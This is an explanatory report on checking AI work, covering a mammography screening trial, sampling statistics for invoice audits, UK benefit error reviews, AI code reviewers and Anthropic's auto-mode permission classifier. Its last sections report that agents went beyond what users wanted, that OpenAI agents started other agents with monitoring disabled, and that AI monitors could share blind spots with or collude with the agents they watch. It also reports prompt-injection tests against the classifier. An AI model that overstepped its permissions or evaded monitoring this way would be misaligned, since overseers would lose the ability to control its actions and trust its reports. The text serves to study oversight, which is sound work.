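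In the AI group, a commercial system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). Radiologists were told to read the image before switching on the marks, and to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

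| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared after screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. The number of false alarms did not rise significantly.

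The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. These are the nearest equivalent to escaped errors, although some of the tumours may not have been visible at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The true rate with AI could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher. The team had decided beforehand to accept an increase of less than 20%, so the new method passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced that fewer cancers were missed. The AI group did have fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but the difference could be chance.

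The MASAI trial is good evidence that people can check less without losing quality when AI directs their effort. It is weaker evidence for letting the AI decide anything alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. The closest business equivalent is a company that used to require two approvers for every payment and now requires only one for low-risk payments.

The trial also removed the second reader from most mammograms and showed radiologists the risk scores and marks at the same time. Removing the second reader is unlikely to have revealed more cancers by itself, so the gain probably came from the scores and marks. Radiologists may have looked harder at images with high scores. A company that only reduced the number of readings might get a worse result.

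Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early tumour, which is reassuring. But *Augmentation or erosion* points out that none of the trial's three reports measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

The risk score often fails to flag cancers that people also miss, a problem similar to the invoice system's confident errors. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* tested two versions of the system on past screening exams, one with the same version number as in MASAI. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the cancers that people had missed would have gone to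 a single reader. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5%, while the second stayed at about 45%. An upgrade can therefore make a system better at ranking the cases that people already get right without improving it on those they miss.

Companies could copy the way the team introduced the change. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a safety check planned for when 80,000 women had enrolled. The new method had to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women, and it found 6.1, against 5.1 with double reading. An accounts department could decide which result would make it stop, then assign invoices at random to the old and new kinds of review for a few months. It would also need a way to find the errors that both kinds miss, as the Swedish team did by following the women for two years.

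### When AI alone does better than people with its help

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a randomised trial that scored doctors on their diagnostic reasoning in written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Written cases suit a language model because someone else has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to record. Even so, the doctors with access to GPT-4 made little use of the better answers it could give.

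*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model of when this should happen. In this model, the benefit of giving a person AI advice is the value of what the advice adds to her own knowledge, minus the harm from misusing it. If the harm is larger, she decides better without the advice.

The misuse they study is correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when both rely on the same evidence. Suppose a reviewer reads a smudged invoice total as $400, and the print gives three-to-one odds that she is right. The AI also reads the smudge as $400, which should not change those odds because it used the same print. If she treats its reading as independent confirmation, she multiplies three by three and thinks the odds are nine to one.

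She then finds an order for a different amount, which should count four to one against the reading. The correct odds that the reading is right are now three to four, so it is probably wrong and she should hold the invoice. But she puts the odds at nine to four in its favour and approves the invoice, a mistake she would not have made without the AI.

How much harm this does depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Amin and colleagues work out which arrangement performs best as the AI improves but people keep using its advice just as badly.

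| Overlap | Best arrangement, from a weak AI to a strong one |
|---|---|
| Low | Person with AI advice, then AI alone |
| Intermediate | Person alone, then person with AI advice, then AI alone |
| High | Person alone, then AI alone |

With high overlap, having the AI advise a person is never the best choice, because she gains almost nothing from the advice and double-counts it. In every row, a strong enough AI does best alone. That conclusion depends on people not getting better at using advice, and Amin and colleagues argue that training them to use it better would delay the point at which the AI should take over.

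The fact-checking experiment fits the first row fairly well. The participants' own judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's, so the overlap was low. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also shifts from favouring advised people towards favouring the AI alone. But the participants made a different mistake from the one in the model. They put too much weight on their own information and did not mainly double-count the AI's. The model's pattern may therefore hold for more than one kind of mistake, though one experiment and one projection cannot establish that.

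For the invoice company, overlap depends largely on what the reviewer can see. It is high if she has only the scan that the AI has already read, and lower if she also has the payment history or the warehouse records. But those records are digital, so the company can give them to the AI too. To keep the overlap low, the reviewer would then need information that isn't in any system, such as a supplier's explanation over the phone of why it sent the same bill twice.

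## What can spot-checking show, and what does it miss?

The routing calculation assumed that 0.5% of the 8,000 high-confidence invoices, which nobody reviews, are wrong. To test that figure, the company could have an auditor check 15 randomly chosen invoices from each day's 400 high-confidence ones. She would check 300 a month, which would take 30 hours and cost $1,200.

### Catching errors and counting them

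The auditor will catch about one of the 40 errors in the 8,000 invoices. A sample of 300 contains 1.5 errors on average, and she notices 70% of the errors she sees. Even if the company held the sampled invoices until she had checked them, it would spend $1,200 to prevent about $420 of losses.

The same sample is much better at measuring how often the AI is wrong. The precision depends on how many invoices she checks and hardly at all on how many the company pays, so 300 checks would give her an estimate about as precise for 800,000 invoices as for 8,000.

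Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses spot-checking to measure how much it pays out by mistake. According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), specially trained staff reviewed 13,043 randomly selected claims for the latest estimates, about 0.05% of the claims in payment on six benefits. They checked the department's records and usually interviewed the claimant by phone. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) reports the overpayment rates.

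| Benefit | Claims reviewed | Share of claimants | Share of spending overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit (for people on low incomes or out of work) | 3,998 | 0.07% | 8.5% |
| Housing Benefit | 2,976 | 0.16% | 6.2% |
| Personal Independence Payment (for disabled people) | 1,384 | 0.04% | 2.3% |
| State Pension | 1,496 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

DWP estimates that it overpaid £9.9 billion across all benefits, or 3.2% of its spending on them. In its *Report on Accounts* (2026), the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, qualified its opinion on the department's accounts because of such estimates for the 38th year.

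The reviews corrected very few errors. Staff found that about 24% of the Universal Credit claims they checked, roughly 960, were incorrect. At that rate, well over a million claims were incorrect nationally.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditor checks 300 invoices and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of the invoices are wrong and she notices every error, the chance of a clean sample of *n* invoices is:

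(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the error rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, and at higher rates even less often. So if she finds none, she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. More generally, if *n* cases contain no errors, she can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives *n* × *p* ≈ 3 when *p* is small.

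A reviewer who notices only a share *d* of errors sees them at a rate of *p* × *d*, so the company has to divide the limit by *d*:

*p* < 3 / (*n* × *d*)

If a check catches 70% of errors, 300 checks that find no errors put the error rate below 1.43%. Review breaks even at that rate, so the result is just enough to support leaving the high-confidence invoices unreviewed.

The two figures match because of the sample size. The break-even rate is *c*/(*d* × *L*), where *c* is the cost of a review, *d* the detection rate and *L* the loss from an error. It equals the limit when the number of clean checks, *n*, is 3*L*/*c*. The detection rate cancels out because missing more errors raises the limit and the break-even rate by the same proportion. The clean sample a company needs therefore costs three times the loss from one error. If a review cost $4 and an error lost the company $4,000, it would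 need 3,000 clean checks.

Even a good system often fails this test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the auditor gets a clean sample in only about 35% of months. In the other months she notices at least one error, and the company cannot rule out an error rate above break-even. The company can fix this by combining the results of several months.

| Checks | Errors noticed | Estimated error rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
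|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (one month) | 0 | 0% | 1.43% |
| 300 (one month) | 1 | 0.48% | 2.26% |
| 900 (three months) | 3 | 0.48% | 1.23% |
| 3,600 (a year) | 12 | 0.48% | 0.77% |

All these limits depend on a realistic value for *d*. If *d* is really 0.3, 300 clean checks show only that the error rate is below 3.33%. If the auditor never opens the payment history, her *d* for duplicate invoices is close to zero, so a clean sample is almost no evidence that there are no duplicates.

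An organisation can measure *d* by planting errors or by having a second person repeat some of the checks. SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, uses repeat checks. States review about 50,000 cases a year in total, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of those again, according to Fox 5 NY's *USDA*. For the 2025 fiscal year, USDA (2026) reported a national payment error rate of 10.62%, against a threshold of 6% set by Congress. Without the second review, a state whose staff overlooked errors could appear more accurate than one whose staff found them.

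### How long a jump goes unnoticed

Adding up a year of checks works only if the AI stays the same all year. Suppose its provider updates the model and the error rate on confident invoices jumps from 0.5% to 5%. The auditor's 15 daily checks now include an average of 0.75 errors, and she notices about 0.53 of them. On average, she takes about two working days to notice the first error, while some 20 wrong invoices go through each day. The chance that she has noticed nothing is one in three after two days and 7% after a full working week.

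She checks 3.75% of the invoices and notices 70% of the errors in them, so on average she notices about one in every 38 errors, whatever the error rate. She notices a larger jump in the error rate sooner, but it does more damage each day. The company can improve this ratio only by checking more invoices or checking them better.

The sample is still worth its cost if such jumps are at all likely. At a 5% error rate, errors in the high-confidence invoices would cost the company $160,000 a month, and having people review all of those invoices would save it a net $80,000 a month. Catching the jump one month earlier would therefore pay for more than five years of sampling.

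For a faster check on changes in the model itself, Badagi and colleagues recommend rerunning a fixed set of test cases every day and after every update. The company could use old invoices for which it knows the right answers. This might expose a faulty update before the next payment run, but it would not show that a supplier had started sending invoices in a new format, because the test invoices stay the same.

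### When an error is a warning

One noticed error does not prove that the AI has got worse. At the normal error rate of 0.5%, the auditor notices one about every 19 working days. If the company stopped automatic payments each time, it would stop them about once a month even if the AI had not got worse.

Even with a large sample, an estimated rate can change by chance. The estimated overpayment rate for Universal Credit fell from 9.5% to 8.5% in a year. That fall is worth about £800 million at current spending, but DWP says it was not statistically significant. The National Audit Office, which used an earlier figure of 9.7% for the previous year, wrote that the rate had "fallen significantly". Some of the improvement is probably real, because overpayments due to undeclared earnings fell by more than chance would readily explain.

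A control chart is a standard way to separate a real change from chance. Walter Shewhart developed it at the Bell telephone company in the 1920s. The user plots the number of errors found in each period and investigates when that number exceeds a limit, usually three standard deviations above the normal average. In a normal week of 75 checks, the auditor notices an average of 0.26 errors, with a standard deviation of 0.51. The limit is therefore 1.8, so noticing two errors in a week would trigger an investigation.

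A weekly chart counts each week's errors separately, so an error on Friday and another on Monday don't count together. A sequential test instead updates the evidence after every check. A noticed error is ten times as likely at an error rate of 5% as at 0.5%, while a clean check is slightly less likely, so it takes about 72 clean checks to cancel out one noticed error. The auditor can therefore keep a running score, adding 72 points for each noticed error and subtracting one for each clean check. She never lets the score fall below zero, so that a long run of clean checks doesn't delay the alarm when the error rate rises. If the alarm sounds at 100 points, two noticed errors will set it off as long as there are no more than 44 clean checks between them.

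| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarms at the normal rate | Average delay after a jump to 5% | Errors in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noticed error | One every 4 weeks | 2 working days | 38 |
| Two noticed errors in one week | One every 35 weeks | 7 working days | 135 |
| Running score of 100 | One every 29 weeks | 4 working days | 85 |

The running score is much faster than the weekly chart and gives only slightly more false alarms. After the first noticed error, the auditor could check another 100 invoices for $400, instead of the company ignoring the error or stopping all payments. She will notice at least two more errors 87% of the time if the error rate has jumped to 5%, but only 5% of the time if it hasn't.

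### Holding a whole batch

Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a random sample from a batch and uses the result to accept or reject the whole batch, including the goods nobody inspected. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of wartime bullets, where testing every bullet would leave none to ship and testing none could be disastrous in battle.

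Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, working for the Bell telephone company, calculated how large such samples should be and published their tables in *Single Sampling and Double Inspection Tables* (1941). The textbook chapter *Introduction* describes two of their methods. Under double sampling, the inspector takes a second sample only when the first is inconclusive, which reduces the average number of checks. Under rectification, inspectors check every item in a batch that fails and remove the defective ones.

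The invoice company could hold each day's 400 confident invoices until the auditor had checked her 15. If she noticed no errors, the company would pay them all that evening. Otherwise, people would review the remaining 385. On a day with 5% errors, that review would cost $1,540 and save about $5,400.

But 15 checks are too few to make this reliable. On such a day, the auditor would notice nothing 59% of the time, and the company would pay the whole batch. ASQ, an American association for quality specialists, credits Dodge and his colleagues with the concepts of consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad batch, and producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good one. With 65 checks a day, the consumer's risk would fall from 59% to 10%, but the producer's risk would rise from about 5% to 20%, so people would have to review the invoices on one ordinary day in five.

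Dodge and Romig also calculated the worst average quality that a factory using their tables would let through. They assumed that full inspection removes every defect, so their limit doesn't apply to the invoice company, whose reviewers miss 30% of the errors even in batches they review completely.

The savings also disappear if the AI is often wrong. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, advises anyone replacing full inspection with sampling to find out first whether quality is good enough. If most batches fail, people still have to inspect nearly everything.

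The American military turned similar methods into a standard for its suppliers. *Military Standard 105* (Cook, 2022) compares that standard to an experiment that can change along the way, but only by rules set in advance. The company should likewise write down when it will check more or fewer invoices. Otherwise a manager could cut the sample in a busy month, when errors may be more common.

### Choosing which cases to check

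A simple random sample spends most of its checks on ordinary cases. Suppose 400 of the 8,000 high-confidence invoices come from recently added suppliers and 5% of those are wrong. That is 20 invoices, or half of the 40 errors. A random sample of 300 would include only about 15 invoices from these suppliers. For a stratified sample, the auditor divides the invoices into groups and draws from each. If she checked 150 from the newer suppliers and 150 from the rest, she would notice between five and six errors a month on average instead of one.

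She then has to weight the results by each group's share of all confident invoices. Newer suppliers make up half of the sample but only 5% of all confident invoices, so weighting brings the error rate from about 2.6% back to 0.5%. She can also use the separate rates to decide which invoices people should review. Reviewing an invoice from a newer supplier costs $4 and prevents an average of $14 in losses, so the company should send all 400 to people, for a gain of $4,000 a month.

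If a company checks only the cases it considers risky, it will find only the kinds of error it already suspects. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes how the Department for Work and Pensions, in its Targeted Case Review, uses rules to pick out Universal Credit claims that look likely to be wrong, but also reviews some at random to check for new types of error. Badagi and colleagues similarly advise companies to have people review a representative sample of an AI's outputs, regardless of how automated checks have scored them.

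Random cases also show whether the targeting works. DWP uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for Universal Credit advances. Caseworkers receive a mixture of flagged and randomly chosen requests without the risk scores, so the scores cannot influence their decisions. DWP found the model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

The results of the Targeted Case Review are harder to interpret. In 2024–25, its staff found that 20% of the claims they reviewed were incorrect, while DWP had expected 24%. The national random sample, which covers a partly overlapping period, found that 24% of Universal Credit claims were incorrect. The targeting might add little, or the review staff might miss errors that the specialists on the random sample would find. Comparing the random and targeted cases within the programme would be a fairer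 test of the targeting, because the same staff review both.

The auditor also has to consider which cases her sample excludes. If she draws only from paid invoices, she won't find any that the AI wrongly rejected. DWP's sample leaves out refused claims, although the department calculates that including them would probably make little difference to its estimates. An insurance company that sampled only paid claims would miss wrongful refusals, which could be its most harmful mistakes.

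### Errors that samples handle badly

Losses can be large even when the error rate is low. Suppose one confident invoice a month is a fraud that costs the company $100,000. The auditor has a 2.6% chance of noticing it each month, so on average she would take more than three years to notice one. The frauds would raise the error rate by only about 0.01 percentage points but increase the average loss on a confident invoice from $2 to $14.50.

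Financial auditors often sample dollars instead of invoices, so that a $50,000 invoice is 125 times as likely to enter the sample as a $400 one. This helps when the amount is a good guide to the risk. It would not help catch a small change to a supplier's bank details that diverts many later payments.

Errors that affect one small group can also persist for years. In 2021 DWP estimated that it had underpaid 134,000 pensioners and owed those it could trace £1,053 million, with some errors dating back to 1985. People made these mistakes, often by not setting a reminder to review a pension when the claimant turned 80 or their spouse retired. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021), the amount wrongly paid in any one year was too small for DWP's sampling to reveal a significant problem. A separate set of quality checks looked mainly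 at recent changes to a case, such as a new address, rather than whether the whole payment was right. The errors came to light because pensioners, a former pensions minister and a journalist raised them.

An AI system can quickly produce a cluster of errors, because it may repeat the same mistake on every similar case. If one supplier changes its invoice layout and the AI misreads all 20 of its invoices each month, the auditor has a 59% chance of noticing none of them in the first month. But once she notices one, she can find the rest by checking the supplier's other invoices. Finding the cause of each error is therefore especially useful when errors are clustered. The National Audit Office recommended that DWP routinely look for the causes of the underpayments it detected.

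Spot-checking can't replace a person's prior approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting customers' records, because finding the cause of an error afterwards protects only later cases.

Sometimes nobody can tell at the time of the check whether a decision was right. When claimants don't supply the evidence that DWP's reviewers ask for, the department stops the payments and assumes fraud in its statistics. It looks at these cases again after four months. For Universal Credit, it recently began removing the assumed fraud when a returning claimant supplied the missing evidence, which reduced its estimate for 2024–25 by £130 million. A company whose AI assesses loans or insurance claims could recheck its monthly samples a year later, when it would know which borrowers had repaid and which refused claimants had won an appeal.

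## Can another AI do the checking?

A second AI system can check every invoice for a few cents each, whereas human review costs more and sampling leaves some invoices unchecked. In the layered arrangement, one model does the work, a second reviews each result, and people see only the cases the second one flags. This works if the second model flags most of the wrong invoices but not so many correct ones that people end up reviewing nearly everything.

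When a second model flags invoices for a person to review, both have to notice an error to stop it. Suppose the model flags 80% of the wrong invoices and the reviewer recognises 70% of those errors. Together they stop 56%, fewer than either would stop by checking every invoice and having the final say. The company can reduce this loss by holding each flagged invoice until someone has shown that it is right. Reviewers may also do better than usual on flagged invoices, because errors are more common among them and the flag can point to the suspect field.

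### Fixed checks and a model's judgement

Some of this checking needs no AI. Ordinary software can add up the lines of an invoice, compare the price with the purchase order and search for an earlier payment of the same amount to the same supplier, which would catch the duplicate packaging bill. These checks are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. A model's judgement can be wrong, but it is useful where nobody can write a rule, such as deciding whether a consultant's description of her work fits the contract.

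In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) of Amazon measured how much an outside check helps. They gave ten AI coding agents series of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. After every request, they checked the code with hidden tests based on those of the projects' human developers. The agents also wrote their own tests and submitted their work when it passed, but this self-testing barely reduced the number of mistakes.

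Left alone, the agents completed 51% of the series on average. This rose to 59% when they were told after each failed request that verification had failed, but not what was wrong, and got one chance to repair their work. However, the repairs slightly increased the share of series that included a change that broke something that had worked.

Models that reviewed finished code without the hidden tests were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The tests were so useful partly because human developers had already solved the same problems. A company doing new work has to write its own tests, but an accounts department can check against its existing purchase orders and payment records.

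### The change in Claude Code

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of Claude Code's permission requests by default. From 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in this "auto mode", and in October the company said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps on those plans. By 12 November auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The exceptions include sessions that other software starts and a set-up for American health data.

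Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which an AI model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow or block an agent's riskier actions. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading a file. The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and blocks anything doubtful, and the second reconsiders what the first blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a dangerous action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

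Anthropic's main evidence is the experiment in which 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped six that it had allowed. Adding the testers' checks to the classifier's would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

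The figures for wrongly blocked actions come from an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed, from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate for both stages together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to.

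These are the vendor's tests of its own product. Anthropic concedes that for someone who approves every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

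Outside organisations have also tested auto mode, though at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, which cut the share of such attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to mislead Claude with malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading. None succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no permission checks, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode adds.

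Neither firm compared the classifier with human approval. In an independent comment on the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, but he accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK".

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. People also have to check the quality of Claude's work, because the classifier looks for dangerous actions, and an agent can get a tax calculation wrong without taking one.

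### How many faults AI reviewers find in code

AI reviewers are much less reliable at finding faults in finished work. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, gave three Claude models 90 fixes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a standard set of tests, but after applying stricter tests and rechecking the results, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. They also varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

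| Reviewer and effort | Wrong fixes accepted | Correct fixes rejected | Average cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | 9.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

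At low effort, Opus approved 18 fixes without any recorded reasoning, and six of them were wrong. More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted almost half of the wrong fixes. If one fix in six (16.7%) is wrong before review, 8.8% of the fixes Opus accepts at high effort would still be wrong.

The reviewers may be somewhat better than the table suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting them could have been reasonable. Without those 32, the sample is too small to show that high effort works better than low effort. The wrong fixes were also hard to spot because they had already passed one set of tests. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose software uses AI review this way.

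Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, gave nine review systems 174 code changes, each with one known defect. The best two found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A company that asks its programmers whether they like an AI reviewer's comments could therefore be misled about how many defects the reviewer finds. The language models in this test were older than those in the Django experiment, and a reviewer had to identify the specific defect, which is harder than rejecting the change. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people, not decide alone which changes to accept.

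Even a reviewer this weak could pay for itself because it is cheap. Suppose the invoice company applies one to the 8,000 high-confidence invoices, 40 of which are wrong. It costs ten cents an invoice and flags half of the wrong invoices and 6% of the correct ones. People then review the 498 flagged invoices for about $2,000 and catch 14 errors, which saves $5,600. After paying $800 for the AI review, the company gains about $2,800 a month. It would lose $20,800 a month if people reviewed all 8,000 instead.

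However, about 96% of the flagged invoices would be correct, and human reviewers who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss the flags. The calculation also uses rates from code review, and invoices may be easier or harder to check. If the AI reviewer flagged only a tenth of the wrong invoices, the company would lose about $1,600 a month. That could happen because the first AI was confident about all of these invoices, and the AI reviewer may be confident about the same wrong answers.

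### When both checks miss the same errors

Suppose one automated check catches 80% of errors, a second catches 70%, and either can stop a payment. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3), so together they catch 94%. But an error that gets past one check may be more likely to get past the other, in which case together they catch less than 94%.

Now suppose that the 80% and 70% catch rates apply to only three-quarters of the errors, and that neither check can detect the rest. Together the checks catch 94% of those three-quarters, or about 71% of all errors. Even if they caught every error they can detect, they would catch only 75% of the total. The number of wrong invoices that escape, out of the month's 200, would be 59 instead of 12. The company could easily overlook this if it had tested both checks only with planted errors of the kinds they can detect.

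AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some of this agreement probably arises because one wrong answer looks more plausible than the others, and that answer would also mislead people. But the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

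Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. The paper cites earlier research that gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither measured how well one model reviews another's work.

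People and AI can miss the same errors too. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed (six out of 116). The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise.

Asking the same model again may add as little to a review as it did to reading invoices. When Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 review 20 fixes a second time at high effort, it reached the same verdict on all of them. A different model may do better. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had generated. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

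The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from the difference between the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also had no original output for the Claude reviews, so that side of the comparison is hard to verify.

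Giving the second check different evidence reduces shared errors more dependably. If the check compares the total with the purchase order, a smudge on the scan no longer matters, although errors in the purchase order would still get past it. This does not require a better model, and a fixed rule is often enough.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic uses AI monitors to check the AI agents that do much of its research and engineering. The monitors read transcripts of what the agents did and flag about 100,000 a week. Other AI models filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 a week. Pistillo and colleagues assembled these figures from Anthropic's reports, which cover only its most-used internal platform. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read roughly one in every one to two million. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that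 between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions at OpenAI reached human review.

The 50 transcripts that people read at Anthropic all come from those the monitors flagged, so reading them can show how often a flag is justified but reveals almost nothing about what the monitors missed.

Pistillo and colleagues worry that an agent whose goals differ from its developers' could influence how the company trains and tests its next models, without anyone noticing. AI monitors could have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, or even collude with them, and they do not cover everything. OpenAI has reported cases in which its agents started other agents with monitoring disabled.

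The few human reviewers could also be overwhelmed. At 50 transcripts a week, they would take almost two years to clear a burst of 5,000 flags, though Pistillo and colleagues accept that people might work faster in an emergency. Even a single flag can take hours to act on. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours after the review began.

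The companies have practical reasons for handing this work to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that delegating a growing share of AI development to AI is speeding up the company's work. On permission requests, Anthropic argues that people cannot give proper attention to dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Both companies recognize the danger. OpenAI has warned that people could become unable to oversee research they no longer understand. People at both companies still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model.

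The numbers do not measure how much harmful activity gets past the monitors. A company that reads 50 transcripts could catch nearly everything that matters or miss a great deal, depending on how good its monitors are. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Apollo has run such tests on automated checks at both companies, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps.

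The invoice company could run such a test on a much smaller scale by planting wrong invoices at the start of the process and counting how many reach payment. Testing each check separately would not be enough, because two checks that each catch 80% of the planted errors could together catch anywhere from 80% to 100% of them.

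## What work is left for people, and can they stay good at it?

An accounts department whose AI processes the invoices and checks many of them still needs people to decide exceptions, review totals and trends, audit samples, hear appeals and set the rules the AI works under. One person may do several of these jobs in a day.

### The five jobs

An exception handler works through the cases that the system could not settle. She might open an invoice with no order number, search for the order under the supplier's old name, ring the warehouse and then decide whether to pay. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. Customer service workers there handled some customers themselves while supervising an AI agent that answered standard questions. They could take over from the AI at any point, and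 an algorithm passed them chats when the AI could not handle the question or the customer was getting annoyed. A person took over in 65% of the 11,069 chats that the AI handled.

Someone who checks totals and trends rather than individual invoices might notice that the company spent a third more on packaging this month without shipping more goods. Such checks can expose an error that the AI makes confidently and often, but a single duplicate payment of $400 would be too small to notice in the total. The checker also has to know what the figures normally look like to spot an unusual one. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, mentions operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

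Auditors take a sample of finished cases and work out whether each decision was right, as DWP's reviewers do with random benefit claims.

Appeals come from the people affected by a decision. A British benefit claimant who disputes a decision must usually ask the Department for Work and Pensions to look at it again before going to an independent tribunal, so the department needs staff to reconsider those cases. In accounts, a clerk does similar work when a supplier calls about an invoice the AI rejected. Appeals uncover errors that sampling missed, but only those that hurt someone who then complains, and a supplier that was paid twice has little reason to report it.

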